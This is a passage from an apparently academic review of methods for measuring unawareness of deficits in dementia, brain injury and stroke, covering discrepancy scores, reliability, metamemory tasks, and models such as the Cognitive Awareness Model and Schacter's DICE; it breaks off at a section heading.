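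Wives caring for husbands reported one or two more difficulties on the nine-item checklist than husbands caring for wives, even though the husbands with dementia scored slightly better on a short cognitive test. The wives were also more stressed. Carers' expectations may also affect their reports. They reported fewer difficulties for partners over 80 than for younger ones, perhaps because they attributed more of what they saw to age.

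The relationship between patient and informant mattered less than one might expect. In the data of Martyr and colleagues, spouses' gaps were within half a point of other informants' gaps, and the interval for the difference included zero. Alexander and colleagues found no link between the quality of the relationship and either the carer's rating or the size of the gap after adjusting for other factors. In *The influence of psychological, social and contextual factors*, Clare, Nelis and colleagues found that carers in poorer relationships rated social and emotional functioning more negatively, but an unhappy spouse may judge this more personally than the ability to manage a bank account.

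Patients' answers can be biased too. People with dementia who were depressed had gaps 1.7 points smaller, perhaps because depression makes people more realistic about themselves or leads them to report problems they don't have. Patients who received less than an hour of care a day had gaps 2.8 points smaller than those who received between one and ten hours. They may have had fewer problems to overlook, or their relatives may have spent less time with them. Together, the characteristics that Martyr and colleagues measured explained 20% of the variation in the gap. The other 80% includes true differences in awareness and unmeasured error.

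Patients sometimes judge their own abilities more accurately than their relatives or carers do. Martyr and colleagues cite earlier work in which people with dementia estimated their everyday abilities more accurately than their carers, who tended to exaggerate the difficulties. In *Self versus Family Ratings of the Frontal Systems Behaviour Scale*, a study of adults who had a head injury as children, those who reported more executive problems scored lower on tests of executive function (a correlation of −0.50), while their families' ratings correlated only −0.20 with the scores. A discrepancy score treats the family's rating as correct, so in a group like this it would count some accurate patients as unaware or overly pessimistic.

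#### The same relative in two measures

The correction for reliability assumes that errors in the two measures are unrelated. That assumption often fails for the interview and the questionnaire, because a caregiver who makes the patient's memory sound worse than it is can raise both scores and so inflate the agreement between them.

If the relative's peculiarities account for a share a of the variation in one score and a share b in the other, they add √(a × b) to the correlation between the scores. If stress were the only peculiarity and accounted for 7% of the variation in each score, it would add 0.07. Other peculiarities could make the total larger. In the head injury study by Sherer, Hart and Nick, about half of the variation in the patient-relative discrepancy came from the relative's ratings, and these correlated at only about 0.4 with a clinician's. Up to about 30% of the variation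 in the discrepancy could therefore be peculiar to the relative. If the same peculiarities accounted for 10% of the variation in an interview rating, they would add about 0.17 to the correlation.

Subtracting 0.17 from the 0.61 that Tondelli and colleagues found would leave 0.44. Nobody has measured the 10%, and the researchers screened caregivers for distress, so the inflation may be much smaller. But correcting the 0.61 upwards for unreliability, without also allowing for both methods' reliance on the same relative, would exaggerate how well they agree. A study could avoid this by having the clinician rate the patient without hearing from the relative, or by using one relative for the interview and another for the questionnaire.

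### The test score inside the performance discrepancy

The performance discrepancy doesn't depend on a relative, but it is calculated from the test score, so a low score raises it however aware the patient is. If every patient gave a rating of 2 out of 4 after every test, the discrepancy would be 2 minus the test score. It would then rank patients by their test scores, in reverse, and show nothing about differences in awareness.

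Real patients' ratings vary, but the effect is still strong. If self-ratings and test scores have the same spread and are unrelated, the discrepancy will correlate at −0.71 with the test score. If self-ratings and test scores correlate at 0.5, that figure will be −0.50. In the data of Tondelli and colleagues, it ranged from −0.51 to −0.82 on four of the tests. On the fifth, the Stroop test, the discrepancy correlated at 0.73 with the number of errors, so patients who made more errors had higher discrepancies. We would expect the most extreme figure, −0.82, if self-ratings were unrelated to test scores and had a spread about 70% as wide.

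The next table shows how this affects agreement with the interview, using the correlations that Tondelli and colleagues published. The first three columns of figures omit the sign of each correlation, since worse performance went with more unawareness in every case. The last column is the partial correlation between the discrepancy and the interview rating, controlling for the test score.

| Test | Test score and its own discrepancy | Interview and discrepancy | Interview and test score | Interview and discrepancy, same test score |
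|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling a list of words | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Recalling a short story | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Redrawing a complex figure | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Frontal Assessment Battery | 0.82 | 0.34 | 0.49 | −0.10 |
| Stroop test (errors) | 0.73 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

For all five tests, the plain test score agreed with the clinician's rating slightly better than the discrepancy did, so adding the patient's own opinion, the only part of the discrepancy that could reflect awareness, did not help. When the test score is held constant, the average correlation between the discrepancy and the clinician's rating falls from 0.30 to 0.07. Each partial correlation is uncertain by about 0.4 in either direction, so these results don't prove that performance discrepancies are useless. Controlling for test scores may also remove some real agreement, because memory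 loss may itself cause unawareness. Still, much of the modest agreement between performance discrepancies and interviews could arise because more impaired patients do worse on both.

### Questionnaires and tasks in healthy people

People without brain disease often describe themselves in ways that agree only weakly with what they do on a task. Dang, King and Inzlicht, in *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?*, collected results from large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, willingness to take risks and creativity. The average correlations between questionnaires and tasks meant to measure the same thing ranged from 0 to 0.20. By that standard, the 0.30 and 0.36 that Tondelli and colleagues found for performance discrepancies are not especially low.

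Part of the disagreement arises because many tasks are unreliable measures of individuals. Hedge and colleagues tested students on seven well-known laboratory tasks twice, three weeks apart. One was the Stroop task, in which people are slower to name the colour of the ink when the word spells a different colour. The task is excellent for showing an effect in a group but less good for ranking people, because nearly everyone slows down by a similar amount. The reliabilities of the main measures ranged from 0 to 0.82, and most were well below those of an impulsivity questionnaire.

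The Stroop effect is a difference between two conditions, and subtraction causes the same problem for it as for measures of awareness. In a similar task, students responded to a central arrow and ignored the arrows around it. Their response times had reliabilities of 0.74 when the arrows matched and 0.66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only 0.40. Lack of variation between people is probably less of a problem for performance discrepancies in dementia, because patients differ a lot in how wrong they are about themselves. But these discrepancies are still difference scores, and each one in Tondelli and colleagues' study rests on a single self-rating on a five-point scale.

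Correcting for unreliability gave mixed results. When Hedge and colleagues compared four tasks of self-control, the correction raised one correlation from 0.52 to 0.90, which suggests that those two tasks measure nearly the same thing. But it raised the correlation between slowing on the Stroop task and slowing on the arrows task only from 0.14 to 0.25, and several other correlations were negative. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* lists correlations between the Stroop and arrows tasks from 12 publications, all between −0.05 and 0.23. In *Low and Variable Correlation Between Reaction Time Costs and Accuracy Costs*, the correction raised a typical correlation between two scores from the same task from about 0.3 to about 0.5, and the researchers concluded that poor reliability could not fully explain the low correlations.

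More reliable tasks would help settle how much of the weak agreement is due to measurement error, and some now exist. *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks* presents redesigned versions of several of the standard tasks that measure differences between people reliably in under 100 trials each.

However, even reliable measures can disagree. Dang and colleagues point out that some reliable tasks are only weakly related to questionnaires on the same subject. They think the two kinds of measure involve different processes. On a questionnaire, people describe how they usually behave across many situations, while on a task they do their best in one unusual situation. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control* adds that a questionnaire about the past four weeks averages over far more behaviour than one laboratory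 session. *Do Rating and Task Measures of Control Abilities Assess the Same Thing?* similarly concludes that ratings and tasks seem to cover different aspects of self-control. The largest comparison is by Bagaini et al. (2025), who pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Self-reports were more stable over time than behavioural measures, and the measures agreed poorly overall.

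The closest parallel to awareness research is work on metacognition, people's knowledge and monitoring of their own thinking. In *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, healthy people answered eight questions about how well they monitor their thinking, then did a reasoning test and a perceptual task. The questionnaire was reliable, with an internal consistency of 0.86, but people who said they monitored themselves more were, if anything, worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Random measurement error can shrink a positive correlation to nearly zero, but it doesn't make it negative.

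*Assessing Metacognitive Regulation during Problem Solving* suggests how a negative relationship might arise. It compared students' questionnaire answers with what they said aloud while solving problems. Students who made more comments about their own understanding reported less monitoring on the questionnaire afterwards. Struggling students may comment more on their confusion, then be unaware of how much they struggled or embarrassed to admit it. Either would create a real difference between the two measures, which correcting for reliability would not remove.

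### How far error alone could go

For interviews and questionnaires, measurement error can explain a substantial part of the disagreement, and in some studies nearly all of it. If both instruments in the head injury study by Ownsworth and colleagues had a reliability of 0.7, the observed correlation of 0.65 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.93. The same reliabilities would raise the correlation of 0.44 from Clare and colleagues only to 0.63, which leaves 60% of the variation unshared. Relatives who contribute to both measures make all of these estimates too high by an unknown amount.

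We can estimate how unreliable the performance discrepancies would have to be for measurement error to explain their lower correlations with the other measures. Suppose the interview and the questionnaire that Tondelli and colleagues used had the reliabilities estimated earlier, 0.85 and 0.87. The true correlation between them would then be about 0.71. If each performance discrepancy also had a true correlation of 0.71 with both, its reliability would have to be only 0.2 to 0.3.

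That is very low, but the data are compatible with it. If the five discrepancies measured one trait equally well, the average correlation between them, 0.24, would equal the reliability of each. The average of the five discrepancies would be much more reliable than any one of them. From the published correlations, it would correlate at about 0.48 with the interview and 0.58 with the questionnaire, not far from the 0.61 between those two. Some of that gain would come from ability, however, because averaging the discrepancies also averages the five test scores used to calculate them.

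The rest may not all be error, either, because anything specific to one test counts as noise in the 0.24, including a patient's lasting blind spot for one kind of mistake. Repeating the tests a few weeks later would help separate lasting blind spots from random error, because only the error would change.

Clare and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 between the discrepancy for daily activities and the accuracy of patients' judgements on memory tests. This is the hardest result to explain by measurement error, because both measures would need reliabilities of about 0.18 for the true correlation to be even 0.6. The mismatch between memory tests and questions about daily life remains the more likely explanation.

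## Stored beliefs about oneself and monitoring during a task

Measurement error may not fully explain why performance discrepancies disagree with the other two methods. Many researchers attribute the rest of the disagreement to the difference between stored self-knowledge, which people use in interviews and questionnaires, and online monitoring, which they need to rate their performance on a test they have just taken. If disease can damage either ability without damaging the other, the scores will disagree even if they are reliable.

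This explanation can fit almost any low correlation after the fact. Testing it requires a model of how stored self-knowledge and monitoring during a task depend on each other.

### From a pyramid to two processes

*Awareness and compensation in postacute head injury rehabilitation* (Crosson, Barco and colleagues, 1989) divides awareness into three abilities. Intellectual awareness is describing one's deficit, emergent awareness is noticing a difficulty as it happens, and anticipatory awareness is foreseeing when the deficit will cause difficulty.

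The ways a patient can compensate depend on which kind of self-awareness he lacks. A man who can say that his memory is poor can make a habit of writing everything down. If he also notices when he has stopped following a conversation, he can ask the speaker to go back. If he can foresee that a long meeting will be too much for his memory, he can take a notebook to that meeting and leave it at home on other days. A patient with none of these abilities needs another person, or an alarm, to prompt him.

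Crosson and colleagues arranged the abilities as a pyramid with intellectual awareness at the base, because people can hardly notice or foresee the effects of a deficit they don't know they have. If this is right, a patient may do well in an interview and badly at noticing errors, but the reverse should not happen.

Suppose that 60% of patients can describe their deficit, 40% notice their errors, and everyone who notices their errors can also describe their deficit. The two yes-or-no labels would correlate at 0.67. If the figures were 80% and 30%, the correlation would be 0.33. A pyramid without exceptions could therefore produce the moderate correlations that are common in this field, but it would not easily produce a correlation of zero.

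Toglia and Kirk (2000) argued that a hierarchy is too simple. They separated the knowledge and beliefs that people hold about themselves before a task from the awareness that the task activates. In their model, each affects the other to a degree that depends on the demands of the task and the situation. A patient who catches his mistakes but insists in an interview that nothing is wrong contradicts the hierarchy but is consistent with their model.

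If they are right, interviews and informant discrepancies should agree with each other, because both draw on knowledge the patient already has. Ratings given around a task should agree less well with either, and should change from task to task. This fits the results of Tondelli, Barbarulo and colleagues, who tested 27 patients and found an average correlation of only 0.24 among five performance discrepancies. But the model doesn't predict the size of any correlation, so only a consistently strong link between questionnaires and task ratings would be evidence against it.

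### The Cognitive Awareness Model

Agnew and Morris proposed the Cognitive Awareness Model in 1998. *Anosognosia in dementia with Lewy bodies*, a systematic review, describes it as the most widely accepted model of unawareness. The model traces how a single failure, such as a woman forgetting to meet a friend for lunch, does or does not become something she knows about herself.

1. Her "personal data base", a store of general facts about herself drawn from past experience, contains the belief that she keeps appointments.
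2. A comparator checks the missed lunch against this belief and registers a mismatch. The model has separate comparators for memory, movement and other abilities, and a central executive system supervises them.
3. The mismatch reaches the Metacognitive Awareness System, and she consciously recognises that she forgot.
4. Her personal data base takes in the episode, and she comes to believe that her memory has got worse.

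A fault at different points in this sequence gives three forms of unawareness, and they leave different traces in the measures.

| Form | What goes wrong | Rating given just after a test | Interview and questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive | The comparator never registers the error as unusual | Unaware | Unaware |
| Mnemonic | The patient recognises the error, but it never enters the personal data base | Aware | Unaware |
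| Primary | The Metacognitive Awareness System fails, so no error reaches consciousness | Unaware | Unaware |

The correlation between measures then depends on how many patients have each form. Suppose a questionnaire labels 60 patients in a sample of 100 as unaware. If 15 of the 60 have the mnemonic form and the rest have one of the other two, the questionnaire label and the label from a rating just after a test will correlate at 0.74. If 45 have the mnemonic form, the correlation falls to 0.34. Since the model is compatible with such different values, researchers have to test it by following each patient's judgements before a test, straight after it and some time later.

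In this model, a prediction that a patient makes before ever trying the test belongs with the questionnaire, because the patient has no performance to monitor yet and can only consult the personal data base. The model implies that such predictions will differ from ratings made after the test in patients with the mnemonic form, although researchers often treat the two as interchangeable.

Morris and Mograbi (2013), in *Anosognosia, autobiographical memory and self knowledge in Alzheimer's disease*, revised the model to explain how memory loss degrades self-knowledge. They reviewed evidence that patients fail to update what they know about their own performance. Patients also lose memories of particular events, so general facts make up more of what they remember about themselves. Lenzoni, Morris and Mograbi (2020), in *The Petrified Self 10 Years After*, describe the result as a stable but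 outdated self-image, and consider the mnemonic form the main one in Alzheimer's disease. If so, interviews and questionnaires should agree in these patients, and ratings given straight after a test should be more accurate than either. Morris helped to create the model, so neither paper is an independent assessment of it.

### A test of the split after head injury

In *Awareness of deficits in traumatic brain injury*, O'Keeffe, Dockree and colleagues (2007) studied 31 people with head injuries and 31 healthy controls. They measured stored self-knowledge with an interview and by comparing patients' and informants' answers to three questionnaires. For emergent awareness, they recorded whether people noticed their own errors during sustained-attention tasks. For anticipatory awareness, they asked people to predict their performance on two cognitive tasks. They averaged the scores for each kind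 of awareness into a composite.

Stored self-knowledge correlated at 0.18 with one of the online composites and at 0.01 with the other, while the two online composites correlated at 0.72 with each other. We would expect this pattern from Toglia and Kirk's model but not from the pyramid, where stored self-knowledge is the base and should support both of the other abilities.

With only 31 patients, the 95% intervals are about −0.19 to 0.50 for the correlation of 0.18, −0.35 to 0.36 for 0.01, and 0.49 to 0.86 for 0.72. A moderate link between stored self-knowledge and online monitoring is therefore still possible. The evidence that the correlations of 0.72 and 0.18 differ is stronger. If the true correlations were equal, a gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred samples of this size.

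Averaging makes the low correlations harder to interpret. Suppose that noticing errors correlated at 0.4 with the interview score and at zero with each of the three questionnaire discrepancies, and that these four scores correlated at 0.5 with one another. The average of the four would correlate at only about 0.13 with noticing errors, which would mostly hide a real link between interviews and monitoring.

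Sustained attention may explain part of the high correlation (0.72) between the two online composites, since people with better sustained attention did better on both. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because it would have to correlate at about 0.85 with each composite.

The composites differ in more than timing. The interview and questionnaires covered everyday competence and behaviour, and the questionnaires judged people's answers against an informant's. The online measures covered performance on laboratory tasks. Any of these differences could have lowered the agreement between the scores. Asking the same people for a general opinion of their own attention and for judgements during attention tasks would remove the difference in subject matter while keeping the difference in process.

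The executive form of unawareness implies that people with worse executive function should know less about their deficits. Results are mixed. O'Keeffe and colleagues found that patients with high and low self-awareness did not differ on standard cognitive tests, although those with low self-awareness were more disinhibited and had more trouble with other people.

Bivona, Ciurli and colleagues (2008), in *Executive function and metacognitive self-awareness after Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, did find a link in 37 patients, but only on one test. In that test, people sort cards by a rule that the examiner changes without warning, and they have to work out the new rule from feedback. Patients who stuck to the old rule had larger discrepancies with their relatives. Tests of planning and word-finding showed no link. Perhaps the link depends on the ability to give up a belief when the evidence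 turns against it, which only the card test measures directly.

### Predicting one's own memory, question by question

The strongest evidence that monitoring does go with clinical awareness comes from Alzheimer's disease. In *Objective Metamemory Testing Captures Awareness of Deficit in Alzheimer's Disease* (2007), Cosentino, Metcalfe and colleagues briefly interviewed 24 patients with mild to moderate disease about their memory. Two neuropsychologists independently rated each patient's awareness from 1 (angry denial) to 5 (full awareness), and their ratings agreed closely (0.90).

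The patients then learned five obscure facts, such as who supposedly killed Jesse James. The examiner showed them each question, said the next page had eight possible answers, and asked whether they would know the right one, "Yes, Maybe, or No". The patients then chose an answer. The researchers ran four rounds with the same facts, which gave 20 predictions per patient. A second task used the positions of designs on a grid.

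Cosentino and colleagues calculated two scores from these predictions. One is discrimination, which they call resolution. It is based on every pair of questions that differ in both prediction and result. C is the number of pairs in which the more confident prediction went with the right answer, and D is the number in which it went with the wrong answer. The score is (C − D) / (C + D), which ranges from −1 to 1.

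Suppose a patient predicts Yes and answers correctly, Yes and answers wrongly, Maybe and answers correctly, and No and answers wrongly. Two pairs of answers count in her favour and one against, so she scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The other score, calibration, is the average prediction (with Yes as 1, Maybe as 0.5 and No as 0) minus the share of correct answers. Hers is 0.625 − 0.5, or about 0.13, which is slight overconfidence.

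The performance discrepancies in earlier studies are calibration scores in this sense, because they measure how far a patient's estimate is above or below their result. Discrimination is calculated without subtracting the test score from the self-rating, so a poor memory does not automatically make it worse. The table shows how both kinds of score related to the interview. Negative figures for calibration mean that patients with less awareness were more overconfident.

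| Task | Score | Correlation with rated awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Discrimination | 0.46 |
| Facts | Calibration, question by question | −0.18 |
| Facts | Calibration, predicted total | −0.30 |
| Positions of designs | Discrimination | −0.03 |
| Positions of designs | Calibration, predicted total | −0.50 |

Only the correlations of 0.46 and −0.50 were significant. The first barely changed (0.48) when the researchers adjusted for general cognitive ability, and rated awareness was unrelated to how well patients remembered the facts, so it is hard to attribute the link to severity alone. But with so few patients, the 95% interval around 0.46 runs from about 0.05 to 0.75, and the same score for the designs showed no link. The results also don't show that calibration is irrelevant, since its three correlations average 0.33 in absolute size, close to the 0.30 that Tondelli, Barbarulo and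 colleagues found between their performance discrepancies and the interview.

Chapman, Colvin and colleagues (2018), in *Cross Domain Self-Monitoring in Anosognosia for Memory Loss in Alzheimer's disease*, repeated the comparison with 35 patients over three visits. Interviewers judged 57% of them unaware. These patients had clearly lower discrimination than the others on a similar task, but calibration did not differ significantly between the groups. The difference in discrimination converts to a correlation of about 0.47, almost the same as in 2007. If the two samples don't overlap, their combined correlation is 0.46, with an interval of about 0.23 to 0.65. Cosentino took part in both studies, so a replication by another team would be stronger evidence.

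In Chapman and colleagues' sample, discrimination correlated at only 0.28 with question-by-question calibration and −0.11 with calibration of predicted totals. A patient can be overconfident throughout and still know which answers are more likely to be wrong. Two researchers could therefore use the same predictions from the same patients, both say they had measured online monitoring, and rank the patients differently.

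These results count against a complete separation of stored self-knowledge from online monitoring. Hannesdottir and Morris found that performance discrepancies were unrelated to interviews, but their discrepancies were calibration scores, which makes the findings easier to reconcile. The results also don't directly contradict O'Keeffe and colleagues, because the interview and the task in the Alzheimer's studies were both about memory, and the researchers did not average the interview with anything else.

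*Modulating the default mode network with deep TMS* (2026) goes beyond a partial link and suggests that clinical unawareness could be a severe form of the same failure of self-evaluation that experiments detect, in milder cases, by comparing confidence with accuracy. A single failure would imply a strong correlation after correcting for measurement error. The interview's agreement between raters was 0.90. If discrimination had a reliability of 0.5, a correlation of 0.46 would correspond to a true one of about 0.69, and with a reliability of 0.3 it would be about 0.89. Reliabilities this low are possible because twenty predictions on a three-point scale make a noisy score, so a single failure remains possible for memory.

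*Trajectories of Self-Awareness Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, a 2026 systematic review, found that reduced awareness generally went with poorer cognitive performance, but that the link varied with the ability tested and with how researchers measured awareness.

### Noticing an error and then losing it

If unawareness takes the mnemonic form, patients should overestimate themselves before a test, correct themselves after it, and later drift back to overestimating. Cosentino and colleagues describe a study in which Ansell and Bucks tested this in people with Alzheimer's disease. Patients tried three times to learn a list of words, and each time they predicted that they would recall more than they did. Their predictions came down with each attempt, and afterwards they acknowledged having done worse than they expected. After a delay they had lost some of this insight but not all of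 it, so the study only partly supports the mnemonic form.

Lenzoni and colleagues review further evidence of this kind. In one study, patients' estimates were more accurate after a test, but an hour later the estimates had returned to their original level. In another, memory training improved both patients' memory and their judgement of it, but they still overestimated what they could do. Lenzoni and colleagues conclude that patients monitor their performance fairly well but fail to update what they believe about themselves.

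Two of the studies in their review complicate this. Patients could predict their overall score, or sensibly revise their prediction, but judged individual items poorly. Their calibration was better than their discrimination, so whether monitoring counts as preserved depends on which of the two we measure.

Poor item judgements may be partly a memory problem. Cosentino and colleagues measured how closely patients' predictions for each question followed their results on the same question in the previous round. On the same −1 to 1 scale, the aware patients averaged 0.73 and the unaware patients 0.03, so the unaware patients' predictions were almost unrelated to their earlier results. This score correlated with rated awareness at 0.71, more strongly than discrimination did.

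The examiner had not told patients which answers were right, so the unaware patients could have missed their errors or forgotten them. Some evidence suggests they missed them. When unsure, they were less likely to answer "don't know" and more likely to pick a wrong answer.

Cosentino, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Examination of the metacognitive errors that contribute to anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, varied the conditions of the task to find out which step fails. Chapman and colleagues' patients also did three versions of the task. In one, the examiner asked patients after each answer whether it was right, and in another the examiner told them. If patients' main problem were failing to detect errors, hearing about each error should have improved their later predictions. Discrimination did not differ significantly between the versions, which suggests that patients failed to store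 or use the information. However, this comparison pooled aware and unaware patients, and 35 people are too few to rule out a modest benefit.

### Knowledge that shows in behaviour

Every measure so far depends on what patients say about themselves, but some patients behave as if they know more than they say. *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, describes people who deny that one side of their body is paralysed and yet avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb. For example, people with two working arms usually lift a tray by both ends, while someone with one working arm puts a hand under the middle. A patient who insists that both arms are fine but reaches for the middle has planned the movement around a deficit he denies.

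Researchers call this implicit awareness, as opposed to the explicit awareness that people express in words. In *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011) tested 12 patients who were unaware of their paralysis. They scored implicit awareness by how far the patients' movements departed from their verbal reports. They also examined whether attempting an action would bring out some awareness of the deficit.

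The opposite mismatch between words and behaviour also occurs. According to *The dual-path hypothesis for the emergence of anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease*, some patients describe their deficits accurately but show no concern about them and act as if they had none, which clinicians call anosodiaphoria. Such a patient would seem aware in an interview and agree with the caregiver on a questionnaire, but might still try to drive.

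In dementia the evidence comes mostly from emotional reactions. *Eliciting Implicit Awareness in Alzheimer's Disease and Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Tondelli, Benuzzi and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which patients with Alzheimer's disease responded emotionally to failing a task, in their own reports and in their facial expressions, despite reduced awareness of how they had done. It also describes an emotional Stroop experiment in which people with dementia were slower to name the ink colour of dementia-related words, however aware they seemed on explicit measures, much as in the study by Clare and colleagues. Their caregivers were slower too. Since caregivers don't have dementia, the delay can show only that a word matters to someone, not that they know about a deficit of their own.

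Tondelli, Benuzzi and colleagues gave a version of this task to 21 patients in a brain scanner. Twelve were classed as aware and nine as unaware, based on an interview rating and an informant discrepancy. The 16 patients with usable timings took an average of 913 milliseconds for dementia-related words, 900 for other unpleasant words and 894 for neutral ones, and these differences were far from significant. However, the scans showed a difference in the posterior cingulate cortex, a region at the back of the brain that responds to emotional words. Its response to dementia-related words, relative to other unpleasant words, was stronger in aware patients than in unaware patients.

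The brain response was weaker in the patients who denied their deficits, which is evidence against the idea that implicit awareness survives independently. But the groups had only 12 and nine patients, so the result needs repeating before it can be relied on much.

The Cognitive Awareness Model now includes a route by which an error can affect feelings and behaviour without reaching consciousness. A patient with the primary form could therefore adapt to a deficit that he sincerely denies. Some patients may simply know about the deficit and prefer not to admit it, like the anxious woman who later said she had known about her memory problems all along. Patients might avoid a difficult task in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers would need to observe them when they had nothing to gain by hiding the problem.

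Either way, the verbal measures miss this knowledge in the same people. Someone who is reluctant to admit weakness may deny it in the interview, tick "never" on the questionnaire and rate a poor test performance as good. That raises the correlations between the methods without making any of them a better guide to what the person knows. The informant discrepancy also misses avoidance, because its questions cover patients' problems but not what they do to avoid them. A man who has quietly stopped going out alone because he gets lost, but tells everyone that his sense of direction is excellent, scores as badly as a man who says the same and goes out alone every morning.

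## Whether unawareness is specific to each ability

A questionnaire about daily activities and a self-rating on a memory test cover different abilities, and patients complete them at different moments. If people can be unaware of one deficit and aware of another, measures that cover different abilities will rank patients differently even when each measure is accurate. The clearest cases of selective unawareness come from stroke. In dementia, where researchers have done much of the work on agreement between measures, it is harder to tell whether unawareness is selective.

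### Stroke patients who are unaware of one deficit only

After a stroke, a patient may deny that an arm is paralysed but admit to a poor memory or another physical symptom. In a German doctoral thesis, *Fehlende Krankheitseinsicht bei Alzheimer-Demenz und methodische Aspekte ihrer Erfassung*, Leicht (2011) argues that self-protection cannot be the general explanation for unawareness, because these patients accept other serious deficits. The argument is not conclusive, since a paralysed arm may be harder to accept than a poor memory.

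To show that two forms of unawareness are separate, researchers look for a double dissociation, in which some patients are unaware of deficit A but aware of deficit B, and others show the reverse. If the mismatch only went one way, one deficit might simply be harder to notice.

Jehkonen, Ahonen and colleagues (2000), in *Unawareness of deficits after right hemisphere stroke*, looked for double dissociations between unawareness of paralysis, of neglect (a failure to attend to one side of space, usually the left) and of being ill at all. Gainotti (2023), in *Is Anosognosia for Left-Sided Hemiplegia Due to a Specific Self-Awareness Defect*, reports that 12 of the 57 patients were aware of either their paralysis or their neglect but not both. Ten of the 12 were unaware only of their neglect, and two only of their paralysis.

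Mismatches therefore occurred in both directions, but they split 10 to 2. If the two kinds were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen only about 4% of the time. The case for two separate forms of unawareness rests on only two patients, who noticed their neglect but not their paralysis. If examiners wrongly recorded one in twenty aware patients as unaware of their paralysis, 40 aware patients would yield about two such cases.

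Gainotti compared 15 studies of unawareness of paralysis with seven of unawareness of neglect, and concluded that people are more often unaware of neglect. He attributes this to the right hemisphere, which in his view works more automatically and less consciously than the left because it lacks language. A simpler possibility is that neglect is harder to notice. As he points out, an examiner can see paralysis at once but needs special tests to show neglect. Similarly, an arm that won't lift is more obvious to the patient than a missed object on the left.

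Neglect does not fully explain unawareness of paralysis. According to *Beliefs in Right Hemisphere Syndromes*, only about half of patients who are unaware of their paralysis have neglect of the space around them, and about a third neglect one side of their own body.

There is also evidence of a more general problem after stroke. Chapman and colleagues cite three studies in which patients unaware of their paralysis tended to monitor themselves poorly in other areas too. Selective and general forms could both exist, in different patients or in the same one.

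### Schacter's model of one awareness system and many modules

Schacter (1990), in *Toward a cognitive neuropsychology of awareness*, proposed a model that allows for both forms. He started with people with brain damage who know things without being aware of knowing them. One patient who could not recognise faces had larger skin responses (a sign of arousal) to familiar faces than to unfamiliar ones. Some people with amnesia learned over months to program a small computer, yet at the start of a session they did not remember having used one. Schacter concluded that the processes that hold knowledge are separate from whatever makes it conscious.

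He called the model DICE, for Dissociable Interactions and Conscious Experience. In it, separate modules handle words, concepts, space and other kinds of knowledge, and another system stores memories of recent events. Activity in a module can change what a person does, but the person becomes aware of that activity only if the module's output reaches a shared conscious awareness system. That system passes information to an executive system, which starts voluntary actions. Skills and habits have no connection to the awareness system, so people never become aware of how they perform them.

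Leicht describes what damage at each point should do to a patient's awareness of deficits.

| Where the damage is | Expected unawareness |
|---|---|
| The conscious awareness system | General, covering several unrelated deficits |
| One module, or its connection to the awareness system | Selective, covering only that module's function |
| The executive system, or its connection to the awareness system | Mainly of complex abilities that depend on the frontal lobes |

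Schacter calls an explanation of unawareness first-order if it places the fault in the awareness system or in a disconnection of that system, and second-order if it appeals only to lost access to one kind of information. He did not claim to have explained awareness, and he called the awareness system "merely a convenient shorthand" for the idea that awareness takes something more than a module.

As with the later Cognitive Awareness Model, how closely the measures should agree depends on how common each kind of damage is, so a moderate correlation cannot test this model.

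Leicht adds that Schacter designed the model to accommodate cases of selective unawareness that clinicians had already described. The model therefore gives no reason to expect selective unawareness in Alzheimer's disease, which may damage awareness in another way. The Cognitive Awareness Model also allows selective unawareness, because it has a separate comparator for each ability. Leicht objects that its developers gave no anatomical evidence for separate comparators. Brain imaging research she cites suggests that midline brain regions divide the processing of information about oneself by type of operation, such as monitoring or evaluating, and not by subject matter.

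### No deficit, no discrepancy

Several studies have reported selective unawareness in Alzheimer's disease. Green and colleagues (1993), for example, found large gaps between patients' and informants' ratings of recent memory and daily activities, but not of attention or memory of the distant past. Leicht argues that such results are hard to interpret, because the gap can only be as large as the deficit the informant reports.

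Suppose a man recognises none of his deficits and a woman recognises exactly half of each of hers. Their relatives rate them identically on three questionnaires, each scored from 0 (no problems) to 20.

| Ability | Relative's rating | Man's own rating | Man's discrepancy | Woman's own rating | Woman's discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 16 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Daily activities | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
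| Attention | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The man has no attention problem, but he would presumably miss one if he had it. Going by the discrepancies, he seems unaware of his memory problems and fully aware of his attention. The woman's insight is also the same for every deficit, although her discrepancies range from 0 to 8.

This confound can also lower the correlation between measures of different abilities. Suppose that each patient overlooks the same share of every deficit, and that this share averages 50% across patients, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. Suppose also that deficits average 10 points with a standard deviation of 4, and that their severity in one ability is unrelated to their severity in another. The discrepancies for two abilities would then correlate at only 0.56, even though each patient's insight is equal across abilities. If the standard deviation of the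 deficits were 6 points, the correlation would be 0.36. Real deficits tend to worsen together, which would raise both correlations.

One remedy is to divide the discrepancy by the relative's rating, which gives 100% for the man and 50% for the woman on both memory and daily activities. But the ratio is unstable when the deficit is small. If a relative rates the deficit at two points, a one-point change in the patient's answer can move the result from 50% to 0% or 100%. Leicht instead recommends examining the discrepancies together with the caregivers' ratings, or comparing abilities in patients who are about equally impaired in each ability.

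Green and colleagues themselves suggested that a general failure to update one's self-image would show up most in the abilities that decline most. Leicht found that later papers repeatedly cited the Green study as evidence of selective unawareness without mentioning this possibility. A 2005 review described the evidence for selectivity, at least between cognitive and emotional symptoms, as fairly clear.

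### Leicht's test in 32 patients

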